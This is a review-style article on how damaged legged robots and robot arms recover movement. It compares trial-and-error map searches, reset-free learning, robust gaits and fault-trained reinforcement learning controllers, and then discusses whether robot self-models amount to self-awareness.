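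T-Resilience needed 25 tests and 20 minutes, compared with a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds for Intelligent Trial and Error, which does the most computationally demanding part of the search in advance. But T-Resilience can produce a gait that wasn't stored beforehand. That might help in cases like the arm's two difficult conditions, although Koos and colleagues tested it on a six-legged robot, not an arm.

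Both methods assume that movements which avoid the damaged part will work about as well as they did before. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, write that this assumption doesn't always hold, but often does for robots that can perform the same task in many ways. A six-legged robot, for example, can take its weight off one leg.

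### Recovering without returning to the start

Most robot learning methods assume that every trial begins from the same state. In a laboratory, a person can carry the robot back to its starting point, but a robot inside a collapsed building has to continue from wherever the last trial left it, which may be facing a wall. An animal can partly avoid this problem. *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* (2016) gives the example of a wounded animal that practices walking and returns to its nest for protection. The paper proposes that a robot should learn what its basic movements do while it carries out its task, and reports promising but preliminary experiments.

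Reset-free Trial and Error, a method that Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper (published in a journal in 2018), develops this idea. Each entry in its map is a three-second walk, classified by where the robot ends up relative to where it started. After each walk, a Gaussian process corrects the predicted displacements. If the map predicts one meter forward and the damaged robot moves 60 cm forward and 30 cm to the left, the software adjusts that entry and similar ones. Because every displacement is relative to the robot's current position and heading, a trial can start anywhere and still provide usable data, as long as the ground doesn't change too much.

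A planning program then simulates many sequences of walks toward the target. It gives 100 points for reaching the target and subtracts 1,000 for hitting an obstacle. Because it draws the outcome of each walk from the Gaussian process's predicted range, an uncertain movement close to a wall tends to score badly. The robot performs only the first walk of the best sequence, and then the software updates its predictions and plans again.

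In simulation, a six-legged robot with shortened or missing legs had to reach 30 targets one after another. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues measured recovery by comparing the number of walks per target before and after damage. If an intact robot needs 8 walks and a damaged one needs 10, the damaged robot has recovered 80 percent of its ability. The robot recovered 52 to 80 percent, depending on the damage, the terrain and the map. With the same planner but no learning, it recovered 38 to 68 percent.

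The researchers also removed the right middle leg of a real robot and ran it five times in each of two arenas. With learning, it needed a median of 13 walks per target instead of 28 in one arena, and 18 instead of 25 in the other. The paper gives no figure for the intact real robot, so it isn't clear how much of the original ability came back.

The robot was also less independent than the one in the 2015 experiments. An external motion-capture system tracked its position, and the software had the obstacles' locations. Planning took up to a minute per walk, so covering the 2.8 meters to a target in 13 walks could take about 13 minutes. Faster computers will shorten the planning, but a field robot would still have to work out its own position and map the obstacles while limping.

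#### A simulated test from October 2026

Kim studies a different weakness of short trials, which is that a gait may work for a second and then deteriorate. His method, persistent profile-guided reset-free recovery, runs gaits for longer in simulation before deployment. The simulated robots are already damaged, whereas Cully and colleagues built their maps with undamaged ones. From 1,944 runs of 12 seconds each, the software learns to predict whether a gait will stay stable, how good it will be early and late in the run, and how much energy it will use.

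After new damage, the robot tries a gait for 0.75 seconds and continues for another 0.75 if it goes well. It then walks for 0.75 seconds with the best gait so far before trying another, up to a limit of ten trials. The software chooses from only 24 gaits, using a cautious estimate of each predicted quantity:

$$L = \mu - \beta\,\sigma$$

Intelligent Trial and Error adds a bonus for uncertainty to each gait's predicted quality, whereas Kim subtracts a penalty. Suppose that one gait has a predicted quality of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.40, and another has 0.45 with an uncertainty of 0.10. The bonus favors the first gait. Kim's penalty is $\beta$ times the uncertainty, and with $\beta$ at 0.5, his value for the first trial, the estimates fall to 0.30 and 0.40, which favors the second. The penalty suits a robot that can't undo the effects of a bad trial.

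The test covered 36 combinations of damage, leg, friction and timing, each with three randomly generated sets of candidate gaits, which makes 108 cases. Kim scores the selected gait from 0 to 1 by combining speed, straightness, energy use and stability, and measures it over three seconds at the end. He compares his method with a simpler search modeled on Intelligent Trial and Error and with a robot that keeps its old gait, whose single result for each combination serves for all three sets:

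| Kim's method compared with | Difference in final quality (95% interval) | Difference in rate of very poor final gaits |
|---|---|---|
| Search modeled on Intelligent Trial and Error | +0.106 (0.065 to 0.150) | −27.8 percentage points |
| No adaptation | +0.086 (0.049 to 0.125) | −17.6 percentage points |

The difference between the two rows shows that the comparison search did slightly worse than no adaptation: its final quality was 0.02 lower, and its share of very poor gaits was about 10 percentage points higher. Beating it is therefore weak evidence, and the second row is more useful. The comparison search also chose from the same 24 gaits, not 13,000, and Kim states that it does not reproduce the original method.

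His method also uses a description of the damage, which the comparison search lacks. The description is an input to its predictions, and the software rearranges each gait around the affected leg. On a real robot, the damage would first have to be diagnosed, a step that Intelligent Trial and Error was designed to avoid.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from searching. After the loss of a whole leg, the method stopped after its first trial in 25 of 36 cases, and it did the same after the loss of a lower leg segment. In those cases the benefit must come mostly from a good first choice. When Kim removed the penalty for uncertainty in a smaller test, final quality fell by 0.068, so the penalty seems to help. The same kind of test did not show that predicting a gait's long-term behavior helps.

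When a joint was locked in place, the search could make walking worse during the recovery period. The old gait still worked fairly well, and the robot walked badly while testing alternatives. Final quality rose by 0.098, but the average score over the whole recovery fell by 0.035, a drop that could be due to chance. A robot with a short distance left to travel might do better to keep its old gait.

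### Searching with a smaller map or none

Two weeks of computing is manageable for a manufacturer, because one map serves every robot of the same design, but it is harder for a team that changes its robot every month. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of measures that define a type. Six measures with five levels each give 15,625 cells, while twelve would give about 244 million.

There are several ways to reduce the number of simulations. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues used only 100,000 per map, 400 times fewer than Cully and colleagues, and obtained about 1,500 walks, which was enough for their robot to reach its targets. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) proposes a version of MAP-Elites meant to need fewer simulations. It relies on the idea that the best solutions of different types have much in common,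 so they are likely to occupy a small part of the space of all solutions, and the algorithm can concentrate its search there.

In *Nine Trials to Recover*, also from October 2026, Zhang tests how well a damaged robot can recover without a map. The paper sets up a benchmark with simulated soft robots, each made of blocks on a five-by-five grid. Some blocks expand and contract rhythmically to move the body. To simulate damage, Zhang disables 20 percent of these active blocks. The software then has nine trials to find a better rhythm by changing the timing of each active block.

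The search starts from the timing that the robot used before the damage. Three trials vary it by small, medium and large amounts. A Gaussian process then chooses the other six by their expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - y_{\text{best}} - \xi)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\text{best}} - \xi}{\sigma}$$

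Here $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best score so far, $\xi$ is a small margin, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and density of the bell curve. The robot keeps the old timing if no trial beats it, so the selected timing scores at least as well as the old one did on the damaged body.

Zhang developed the method on 75 bodies and tested it on 75 new ones. Each body had two versions of the damage, and only the smaller improvement counted. The search improved 69 of the 75 new bodies, and they traveled about half a meter farther on average, or roughly five block widths. It beat random search and three other standard methods by 0.23 to 0.31 points (one point is about one meter). Its lead over another search guided by a Gaussian process was 0.10 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.25, so the test doesn't show which is better.

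Damage reduced the performance of 62 of the bodies, and the search recovered 66 percent of their total loss. The median body recovered only 42 percent of its loss, so a minority of large recoveries raises the overall figure.

This seems to conflict with the ablation by Cully and colleagues, in which searching without a map failed. Those searches began from random gaits, however, while Zhang's begins from a gait that worked on the healthy body. A soft robot on this grid also has at most 25 timings to adjust, compared with 36 numbers for the legged robot. A known good gait can perhaps partly replace the map when the damage is moderate, but Zhang doesn't test this explanation directly. Zhang's task was also easier because the simulator returned the robot to its starting state before every trial, and the robots moved in a two-dimensional world where they couldn't fall sideways.

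Zhang also measured how much each recovered gait stretched the robot's body. Of the 69 bodies that improved, 50 stretched more than they had with the old timing, though the average increase was only about 1 percent. When Zhang accepted only timings that did not increase stretching, the average improvement fell by about half. Stretching doesn't measure wear directly, and the simulation doesn't model fatigue. But a search that rewards only speed does nothing to protect the parts that still work, and a field robot may need those parts for months after it adopts the new gait.

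## Controllers trained in advance to cope with damage

Searching for a new gait takes about a minute even when it goes well, and the robot may fall while trying new movements. Engineers can avoid these trials by preparing the controller for damage before deployment. The simplest way is to choose one gait that works reasonably well across all likely types of damage.

Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, did this for a six-legged robot like Cully and colleagues' machine. They intended the gait as a stopgap until a search finds something better. For each of the two front and two rear legs, they assumed a 10 percent chance of a shortened leg and a 5 percent chance of a missing one. Four legs with three possible states each give 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, damage configurations. The researchers left out the middle legs, whose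 failure affects walking less. The chosen gait $c^*$ has the highest average reward:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \sum_{d=1}^{81} p(d)\,f(c,d)$$

Here $p(d)$ is the probability of damage configuration $d$, and $f(c,d)$ is the reward for gait $c$ in simulation with that damage. The reward is $100 + 50v$ if the robot crosses a finish line within five seconds, where $v$ is its average speed in meters per second, and zero otherwise.

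Suppose that gait A walks at 0.40 meters per second on an intact robot but fails with any damage. Gait B walks at 0.25 on an intact robot and 0.22 with one damaged leg, and fails with two or more:

| | No damage | One damaged leg | Two or more | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 52.2% | 36.8% | 11.0% | |
| Reward for gait A | 120 | 0 | 0 | 62.6 |
| Reward for gait B | 112.5 | 111 | 0 | 99.6 |

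Gait B wins easily, but only because each leg has a 15 percent chance of damage in this calculation. If the chance were 1 percent, gait A would win by 115 to 112. Broken legs appear to be uncommon in the field, so 15 percent is probably too high for most missions.

Simulating damage at random is inefficient for estimating a gait's average reward, because rare configurations can affect it a lot. The loss of both front legs with the rear legs intact, for example, has a probability of about 1 in 550. Paul and colleagues' algorithm therefore fits a Gaussian process to the rewards and simulates whichever configuration would most reduce the uncertainty about the average. It searched the behavior-performance map that Cully and colleagues had built and found a gait with a much higher average reward than the one found by sampling damage at random. On the real robot, the researchers allowed damage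 only to the rear legs. They write that the gait performed well but give no figures.

### Training on random faults

With a single fixed gait, a healthy robot has to walk in a way designed partly for injuries it doesn't have. Reinforcement learning can produce a controller that responds to sensor readings, so the same program can move a healthy body and a damaged one differently. The training program looks for the controller $\pi$ that maximizes

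$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $e$ stands for the simulated conditions, $r_t$ is the reward at moment $t$, and $\gamma$ is a constant slightly below 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. This is again an average over possible conditions. The program draws new conditions at random as it trains, varying the friction of the ground, the weight of the body and, if the engineers wish, the faults.

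Gravina and colleagues train their controller for power loss in this way. In each simulated attempt, which lasts up to 20 seconds, the program picks a random joint and a random moment. From that moment on, it multiplies the joint's torque by a factor $k$:

$$\tau \leftarrow k\,\tau$$

The factor $k$ starts at 0.25, so the controller practices with weak motors before dead ones. Whenever the simulated robot follows its speed commands well enough despite the fault and doesn't crash, the program lowers $k$ for that joint by 0.0125. Reaching total power loss takes 20 successful attempts. The program trains 8,192 simulated robots in parallel on stepped pyramids with steps of 4 to 12 centimeters.

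Training with random variation alone tends to make a controller overcautious, because if it can't tell the conditions apart, it needs one behavior that is safe in all of them. It can do better with information about what has changed.

### Inferring what has changed

One way to give a controller information about damage is to diagnose the damage first. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, trained a network to classify damage from a short series of sensor readings. When the robot's reward drops sharply, the software simulates a healthy robot alongside the damaged one and gives the network the differences between their sensor readings. A single controller then acts on the network's diagnosis and the ordinary sensor readings.

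The researchers considered jammed joints and missing lower legs, with at most two damaged legs at a time, which gives 33 classes for a four-legged robot and 73 for a six-legged one. With 50 readings, the network identified the right class 96.8 percent of the time for the four-legged robot and 87.6 percent for the six-legged one. With 10 readings, accuracy for the six-legged robot fell to 47.8 percent.

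The informed controller earned more reward for forward movement than a controller trained on the same damage but given no diagnosis, by 60.7 percent on four legs and 31.5 percent on six. On six legs, it did no better in about a quarter of the classes. All these tests were in simulation, where damage was the main reason the two robots' readings differed. With a real robot, the simulator's own errors would cause some of the difference.

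Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RMA*, does without damage classes. It works as follows:

1. In simulation, a teacher network receives the true conditions $e$: 17 numbers for the robot's load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. It compresses them into a summary $z$ of eight numbers. The controller receives $z$ with the sensor readings, and training adjusts both networks together to raise the reward.
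2. A student network $\phi$ then learns to estimate the summary without access to the true conditions. It receives only the last half second of sensor readings and commands, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimate $\hat{z}$ and the teacher's $z$.
3. On the real robot, only the student and the controller run.

The two equations in use on the robot are

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1})$$

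$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\,a_{t-1},\,\hat{z}_t)$$

where $x$ stands for sensor readings and $a$ for commands, both at 100 per second. The student updates its estimate 10 times a second.

The student's training data must also include bad walking. If the data came only from a robot walking with the correct summary, it would never include the readings that follow a stumble. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the controller run on the student's estimates, which are poor at first, and record the correct summary alongside each estimate.

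Consider a controller of this type whose training included locked joints. One knee seizes at 50 degrees while the leg is carrying weight:

| Time since the knee locked (s) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded angle | 50° | 52° | 65° | 80° | 90° |
| Measured angle | 50° | 50° | 50° | 50° | 50° |

For the first 0.2 seconds, the readings look much like those of a healthy knee holding still. The fault shows only when the leg should swing forward, because the commanded angle rises while the measured angle stays the same. A healthy motor under load also lags its target, so a gap between the two angles isn't enough to identify a lock. An unpowered knee would also differ from its commands, but it would keep moving as the leg swung. From the whole pattern, the student produces a summary close to the one the teacher would give for a locked knee. The controller was trained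 with the teacher's summary, so it swings the stiff leg from the hip and puts more weight on the other three.

Kumar and colleagues did not train for such faults. They varied motor strength by only 10 percent in either direction, so their results are evidence about adaptation to ground and load, not to damage. In simulation, they compared several versions:

| Information available to the controller | Success rate |
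|---|---|
| The true summary | 76.2% |
| The student's estimate of the summary | 73.5% |
| None (trained for robustness without a summary) | 62.4% |
| The student's estimate of the 17 physical quantities | 56.5% |

The controller's success rate was less than 3 percentage points lower with the inferred summary than with the true one. The controller failed in nearly a quarter of attempts even with the true summary, so a better student could not have prevented most of the failures.

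### A heavy robot with a dead motor

An August 2026 paper by Gravina and colleagues applies a related method to the complete loss of power at one of a robot's 12 leg joints. Their 68 kg robot, Kyon, has less room for error than the small machines in most such studies, because its motors can't move heavy legs fast enough for a series of quick corrective steps.

The researchers train everything in one stage. During reinforcement learning, a second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward the controller can expect, and the training program uses this estimate to evaluate the controller's actions. The critic runs only during training, so it can use information that no sensor supplies, including which joint has failed. The critic compresses this information into a summary of 32 numbers, which the controller learns to reproduce from its own recent sensor readings. Going from one set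 of readings to two brought by far the largest improvement. The researchers chose three sets, which at 50 sets per second cover less than a tenth of a second.

The controller also sets the rhythm of the steps, which starts from 1.25 cycles per second and speeds up or slows down as the robot walks. With a dead front knee, the simulated robot switched to walking on three legs, stepping faster while one foot was on the ground and slower while two were. A comparison controller without this rhythm setting also switched to three legs, but its feet made irregular extra contacts and its healthy joints accelerated more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rhythm setting, because the researchers also changed part of the reward. It also covers only one fault at one speed on flat ground.

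For the main test, they compared three versions of their controller with an "oracle" that received the true fault and noiseless readings. One version was complete, one lacked the history of readings, and one lacked the training term that aligns the two summaries. For each training run of each version, 1,024 simulated robots walked for 25 seconds and lost power in a random joint after the first 5 seconds. The complete version came closest to the oracle, and knee faults were generally the hardest. The paper shows survival times and errors in following speed commands only as graphs, gives no success rates, and doesn't compare the controller with another team's. The evidence from the real robot is a series of photographs of it still walking on flat ground after losing power in a rear knee.

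*FT-WBC* reports how often a smaller four-legged robot carrying an arm avoided falling. Its fault estimator learns from the true fault labels and gives a separate fault probability for each of the 12 leg joints. In simulated trials with one completely powerless joint, the robot avoided falling 80.8 percent of the time on average across six joints. The rate was 52.5 percent when the leg controller ran without the estimator's output, and 29.4 percent for an earlier controller with no provision for faults. When a front knee lost all power, the full system still fell in about a third of trials.

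Success rates from real robots are scarcer because every fall can break something. Kumar and colleagues ran five trials of each indoor task, but only two if a method was failing badly. *Beyond Topology* (2025) tests a failed rear knee motor on a real robot with two trials per method and reports the one in which the robot stayed up longer. This makes every method look better, since a controller that survives half the time will succeed in the better of two trials 75 percent of the time.

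### Skild AI's demonstrations

The robotics company Skild AI has published more dramatic examples. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), a post on the company's website, presents one controller running several robots that were not in its training data. According to the company:

- With a knee locked in software, a four-legged robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking after 2 to 3 seconds.
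- When the engineers jammed the wheels of a wheeled robot, it began to walk, and when they released the wheels, it went back to rolling.
- After the engineers cut off its lower legs, a robot recovered within seconds, whereas with a controller trained for a single robot it flipped over.

The technical paper behind these claims, *LocoFormer* by Liu and colleagues, also comes from the company. Its controller uses a much longer history than the ones above, up to about 18 seconds, which can include earlier falls. In one demonstration, a four-legged robot that started upright on its hind legs fell at first and walked on the third try. Training it required about 500 times as much computing as training a controller for one robot.

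The paper's impressive measurements concern intact robots. On ten simulated robots absent from the training data, each tested in 1,000 simulated environments, the controller covered an average of 96 percent of the distance to its goal without any practice. Controllers trained specifically for each robot averaged 99 percent. The paper describes what happened in the tests with locked knees, jammed wheels and severed legs, but does not say how many times the engineers tried each test or how often the robot failed. No outside group appears to have published a test of the controller. The demonstrations therefore show that such recoveries are possible, but a buyer could not use them to estimate how likely a recovery is.

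The wheel test may also have simulated a fault closer to a power loss than to the jam the company describes. According to the paper, the engineers locked the wheels by setting the motor gains to zero. If both gains in the usual torque formula are zero, the motor applies no torque, so the wheel can turn freely unless friction in its gears holds it.

### Damage outside the training range

Engineers can't train for every possible fault, as Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues point out in *CAPABLE* (2026). Verma and colleagues expected that their network would assign unknown damage to the most similar class it had learned and that the result would often be a suitable gait, but they did not test this.

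Some controllers cope with conditions beyond their training. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs with loads of up to 6 kg, and the real robot carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. A heavier load requires more of the same response, but a fault in a different joint may require a different one.

*CAPABLE* tests that harder case on a seven-joint robot arm. The arm's main controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and the researchers leave it unchanged. A second controller adds corrections of at most a tenth of the largest possible command. It relies on an estimate of how far each joint still moves when commanded. The same network processes the history of every joint, so a pattern it learned from one locked joint can guide its response to another.

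The researchers trained the system with locks on four joints and then tested it with a fifth locked. They used 28 simulated tasks, on each of which the main controller succeeded at least 80 percent of the time with an undamaged arm. With the fifth joint locked, the main controller succeeded 24.8 percent of the time alone and 59.3 percent with the corrections. A comparison network of the same size that didn't treat the joints separately did 17.4 percentage points worse. This is good evidence that a controller can transfer what it learned about one joint to another, but the arm still failed in about two out of five attempts.

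Adaptation can fail completely when damage is severe. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) limits its simulated humanoid's motor and damping faults to the hips, knees and ankles. When the researchers applied comparable faults to every joint, the robot collapsed almost immediately, with or without adaptation. Training on severe damage can extend the range of faults a controller can handle, but engineers have to anticipate such cases. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes the failure of both hind legs, after which the robot has to drag its body.

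A trained controller also gives no warning when the damage is beyond what it can handle, because the student network produces a summary for any history it receives and the controller produces a command for any summary. Intelligent Trial and Error, by contrast, measures how fast the robot walks. Engineers could combine the two by letting the trained controller respond first and starting a search if the robot remains slow. If the search also fails, the robot can stop, which Khoshnazar and colleagues describe as the prevailing response to a detected fault. Stopping is usually safe, but it is expensive if nobody can reach the robot.

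### Is the inferred summary a self-model?

Kumar and colleagues' summary falls short of a self-model because it doesn't by itself predict what a movement will do. The student network outputs eight numbers and the controller outputs target joint angles, so an engineer couldn't use either one to find out where a foot would land after a certain command.

The eight-number summary describes the ground as well as the body, combining motor strength and load with friction and terrain height. When the real robot stepped onto an oily sheet, at least two of the eight numbers changed, and they stayed changed after it regained its rhythm. Kumar and colleagues write that the summary doesn't have to be correct in a "ground truth" sense as long as it leads to the right action. Their results support this, since the version that estimated the actual physical quantities succeeded less often.

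Liu and colleagues recorded activity inside their network while it controlled four kinds of simulated humanoid. The patterns were similar at first but had separated into distinct clusters after five seconds. The clusters show that the network responds differently to different bodies, but they are not evidence that it predicts the results of movements, because a network that merely sorted the robots into four types would produce clusters too. Liu and colleagues call the clusters "embodiment-specific internal models", which comes close to the view that a controller must represent what its commands will do in order to choose good ones for a damaged body.

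The case for a self-model is stronger with *CAPABLE*. Its networks meet the definition during training, when they predict how far each joint and the gripper will move, and Khoshnazar and colleagues use the errors to improve the summary. Once the arm is at work, its software no longer calculates those predictions and passes the summary straight to the controller that makes the corrections.

The software of the 2006 robot could use its revised body model to search for a gait that nobody had prepared, whereas a summary is useful only to the controller that trained with it. If a robot with a dead knee has to crawl under a pipe but its controller has only practiced walking, the summary may not help even if it identifies the fault perfectly.

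## Whether a model of its own body makes a robot self-aware

Hod Lipson, who worked on the 2006 robot and on the arms that learn their shape from cameras, thinks a robot with a model of its own body is already a little self-aware. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger discusses the 2006 robot and concludes that a self-model can be entirely unconscious.

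### Lipson's claim, 2006 to 2025

Lipson's claim has become stronger over time. In 2006 he said that the robot sheds light on machine consciousness, "which is all about internal models", according to Live Science's *New Robot Adapts to Injuries*. *Resilient Machines*, his paper with Bongard and Zykov, is more cautious. It suggests that exploring their own bodies may help machines reach "higher levels of machine cognition", and adds that animals are unlikely to maintain explicit models like the robot's.

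In a 2011 talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), Lipson argued that self-reflection is essential for consciousness and "perhaps ultimately a form of self-awareness". That does not imply that self-reflection is enough for self-awareness. In Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019), he went further and said that any system that can simulate itself is self-aware to some degree. The degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. On this view, asking where one's hand will move and asking why one exists differ only in their time horizon.

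Discussing Chen and colleagues' arm in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), Lipson called self-modeling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he said the arm's version was trivial compared with a human's. According to Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, his group used the phrase "kinematic self-awareness" (kinematics is the geometry of movement) for the arm that learned from a single camera. Lipson hopes that robots will eventually imagine themselves in the future, as people do. He told Quanta Magazine that believing this path will reach human-level cognition is "a leap of faith".

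His definition has the advantage of making self-awareness measurable. When the 2019 arm was intact, its tip came within 4 cm of the predicted position, and after damage it could be 16 cm off. But by this measure, bending the arm makes the robot less self-aware until it retrains, which is not what most people mean by "self-aware".

The rubber-hand illusion, which Metzinger describes, shows that the accuracy of a body model and the experience of having a body can vary separately. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the subject's hidden hand at the same time. The subject comes to feel the strokes in the rubber hand, and when she tries to point to her real hand, her movement swerves toward the rubber one. Her model of her body has become less accurate, but she still experiences having a hand. Lipson's definition of self-awareness measures only accuracy. He expects philosophers to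 object that this isn't what they mean by the term, and replies that his definition is at least concrete.

### A controller that models another controller

People are aware of their thoughts as well as their bodies. In *Towards Self-reflecting Machines*, Zagal and Lipson (2011) tried to give a robot something similar by installing two controllers. The "innate" controller reacts to sensor readings. The "reflective" controller observes and models the innate controller's behavior, then adds filters that adapt it to new situations. The reflective controller cannot inspect or rewrite the innate controller's network.

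Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself* describes a test in which researchers rewarded the innate controller for chasing blue dots of light and avoiding red ones, then reversed the rule. The reflective controller restored the robot's performance without retraining the innate one, by filtering the sensor data so that red dots registered as blue and blue as red. This took four to ten physical trials, compared with thousands for the usual evolutionary methods.

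Lipson describes this as reflecting on one's own thoughts, and he suspects that modeling the body and modeling the mind will turn out to be the same. The reflective controller is closer to self-awareness than a body model is, because it models how the robot chooses its actions. But it treats the innate controller as a black box, so it could in principle model another robot's controller in the same way. Lipson's team did something like this when one robot watched another spiral toward a light and learned to predict its path well enough to set a trap. The published descriptions also don't mention anything that models the reflective controller itself.

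Bongard, who was not involved in the two-controller study, told Scientific American that the work could help robots learn about dangerous situations without physically going through them. He also asked whether self-modeling would still work on larger machines, since these robots had perhaps eight or a dozen moving parts.

### Metzinger's second step

According to Metzinger, the experience of being a self arises from the brain's model of the organism, but selves do not exist as things. He calls the conscious part of that model the phenomenal self-model. Unlike the rest, it is part of a single, overall model of the world. It is also normally transparent, meaning that the system cannot recognize it as a model. Someone holding a book experiences the book, not a representation of it in her brain, and she likewise experiences herself, not a model of herself. Metzinger predicts that if people could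 experience their self-model as a model, the sense of being a self would disappear.

He concludes from the 2006 robot that something need not be alive to have a self-model, and that a self-model helps a machine plan and learn quickly. He calls controlling the body through such a model the decisive first step toward becoming an autonomous agent. But the robot's self-model is not phenomenal. "Awareness obviously is a second step," he writes, and he refers to ten further constraints on conscious experience.

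By Metzinger's definition, only conscious states can be transparent. The fact that a robot doesn't experience its model as a model therefore doesn't make the model transparent or show that the robot has a conscious self. Before his theory could prove anything about the robot's self, someone would have to show whether the robot has conscious states, and transparency can't settle that. In the interview *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018), Metzinger says that there is no theory of consciousness yet.

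Lipson told Scientific American that the 2006 robot had developed "phantom limb" syndrome, because its model included limbs in places where it had none. But Metzinger contrasts the robot with phantom-limb patients, because the robot can revise its model after losing part of a leg. Both descriptions can be true, because the software sometimes inferred the wrong body but could also correct its model after damage.

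The patients also differ from the robot in that they feel the missing limb. Metzinger recounts an experiment by the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran with a man named Philip, whose missing left arm had felt frozen for years. Philip put his right hand beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where his left hand would have been. When he moved both arms, he felt the missing one move, and when he closed his eyes, it froze again. He knew all along that the arm was gone, but this didn't change what he felt. An extra limb in the robot's model is an entry in a simulation that leads to wrong predictions, and nothing in the robot experiment suggests that the robot felt it.

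### What the models contain

One way to test Lipson's claim is to list what goes into each model and what comes out:

| Robot | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot of 2006 | Motor commands and a candidate body | Predicted tilt and movement |
| Arm of 2019 | Motor commands | Position of the arm's tip |
| Chen and colleagues' arm | A point in space and the joint angles | Distance from the point to the arm's surface |
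| Hu and colleagues' arm | A point in space and the joint angles | Whether the arm occupies the point, and whether the camera can see it |
| Zagal and Lipson's robot | Observed behavior of the innate controller | Predicted behavior of that controller |

A robot's self-model consists mostly of geometry and predicted motion. Lipson recalls that the researchers were curious how Chen and colleagues' robot "imagined itself", and that after some effort they obtained a flickering cloud that followed the arm. They made that picture for themselves, and the planning software doesn't need it.

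None of these models represents the process of modeling. The 2006 software kept 15 candidate models of the robot's body and compared their predictions, but no candidate included the fact that it was one of 15. This alone doesn't distinguish the robots from people. On Metzinger's theory, people can't observe their brains constructing the self-model either, and their sense of being a self depends on that inability. But people can learn that they have a self-model and think about it, which none of these robots can do.

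The body models also don't rate any state of the body as better than another. Hu and colleagues' model represents a bent arm and a straight arm simply as two shapes. The bend becomes a problem only when someone gives the arm a task. The two-controller robot came closest to making such a rating, because its reflective controller also modeled whether the innate controller was succeeding. But the researchers defined success, and they reversed the definition during the experiment.

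In the 2018 interview, Metzinger lists four necessary conditions for suffering: consciousness, a phenomenal self-model, transparency, and an ability to represent things as bad for the system. He suggests that a robot could meet the last condition if its self-model included the harm of failing to keep its body in balance. He does not know whether the four conditions together would be enough, so he has recommended that the European Union ban research that risks or aims at creating artificial consciousness. Lipson, by contrast, has described humanlike self-awareness in machines as his group's "holy grail".

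To be self-aware, a system must also represent the modeled body as its own. Hu and colleagues' software did not have to do this, because it could pick out the arm's pixels by their color against a plain background. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) presents a harder test, in which an external camera films a humanoid robot in a scene that can also contain people and other robots. Without being told which body is the robot's, the software compares the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faces with each body in the image, selects the one that matches, and trains a self-model on it.

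This resembles recognizing oneself in a mirror, which Hu and colleagues say only a few species can do, such as humans, chimpanzees and orangutans. But the researchers designed the matching procedure, and it works without a concept of "mine". An identical robot in the same posture, facing the same way, would presumably match just as well.

A list of inputs and outputs may also not reveal whether a system is conscious. In *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure*, White and Tani (2017) look for what is essential to consciousness in a system's dynamics, or how its states change over time. They also distinguish simulated consciousness from what they call formal consciousness. If they are right, the table can't show that these robots lack consciousness, and Lipson's measure can't show that they have a little of it, because it scores only the accuracy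 of the output.

### The engineer's file

A computer-aided design (CAD) file describes the shape of a robot's parts and how they join, often very precisely. It can contain the same information as a learned body model, yet nobody thinks the file is self-aware. Chen and Tan's learned model closely resembles such a file. Their software starts without a CAD template but produces an explicit formula for the robot's position at any joint angles, much like one an engineer would derive by hand.

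Lipson told Quanta Magazine that the benchmark for a learned self-model is the model an engineer writes by hand, and that the aim is to equal or beat it. If the accuracy of its self-model determines how self-aware a robot is, a factory robot that plans with a good hand-written model may be more self-aware than the 2019 arm.

A self-modeling robot builds a model of its own body, uses it to plan and revises it after damage, whereas a file on a disk does nothing. In Columbia Engineering's *Unshackling Robots*, Lipson says that robots must learn to simulate themselves to adapt quickly to situations their creators didn't foresee. Using a model distinguishes the 2019 arm from a file, but not from a factory robot that plans with its engineer's model.

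The remaining grounds for calling a robot self-aware are that it builds its model or can revise it. If technicians copied Hu and colleagues' trained network to a second, identical arm, that arm could plan as well as the first without having built a model, and it would be strange to call only the first one self-aware. Both arms could still revise the model later, but so could a robot with an engineer's model if it had suitable software. The ability to revise a model is useful because it makes a robot less dependent on engineers. The claim that it also makes the robot aware of anything needs a separate argument, which Lipson doesn't give in his interviews.

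*Limping Robots*, from the trade publication Fierce Electronics, makes this criticism more bluntly. It calls crediting the 2006 robot with a sense of self "disingenuous" because the robot is a mechanical device with more flexible programming. The fact that the robot is mechanical proves little unless one already assumes that machines can't be aware. The point about programming is harder to answer, because flexibility is what the experiments measured.

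### Recovery without a revised self-model

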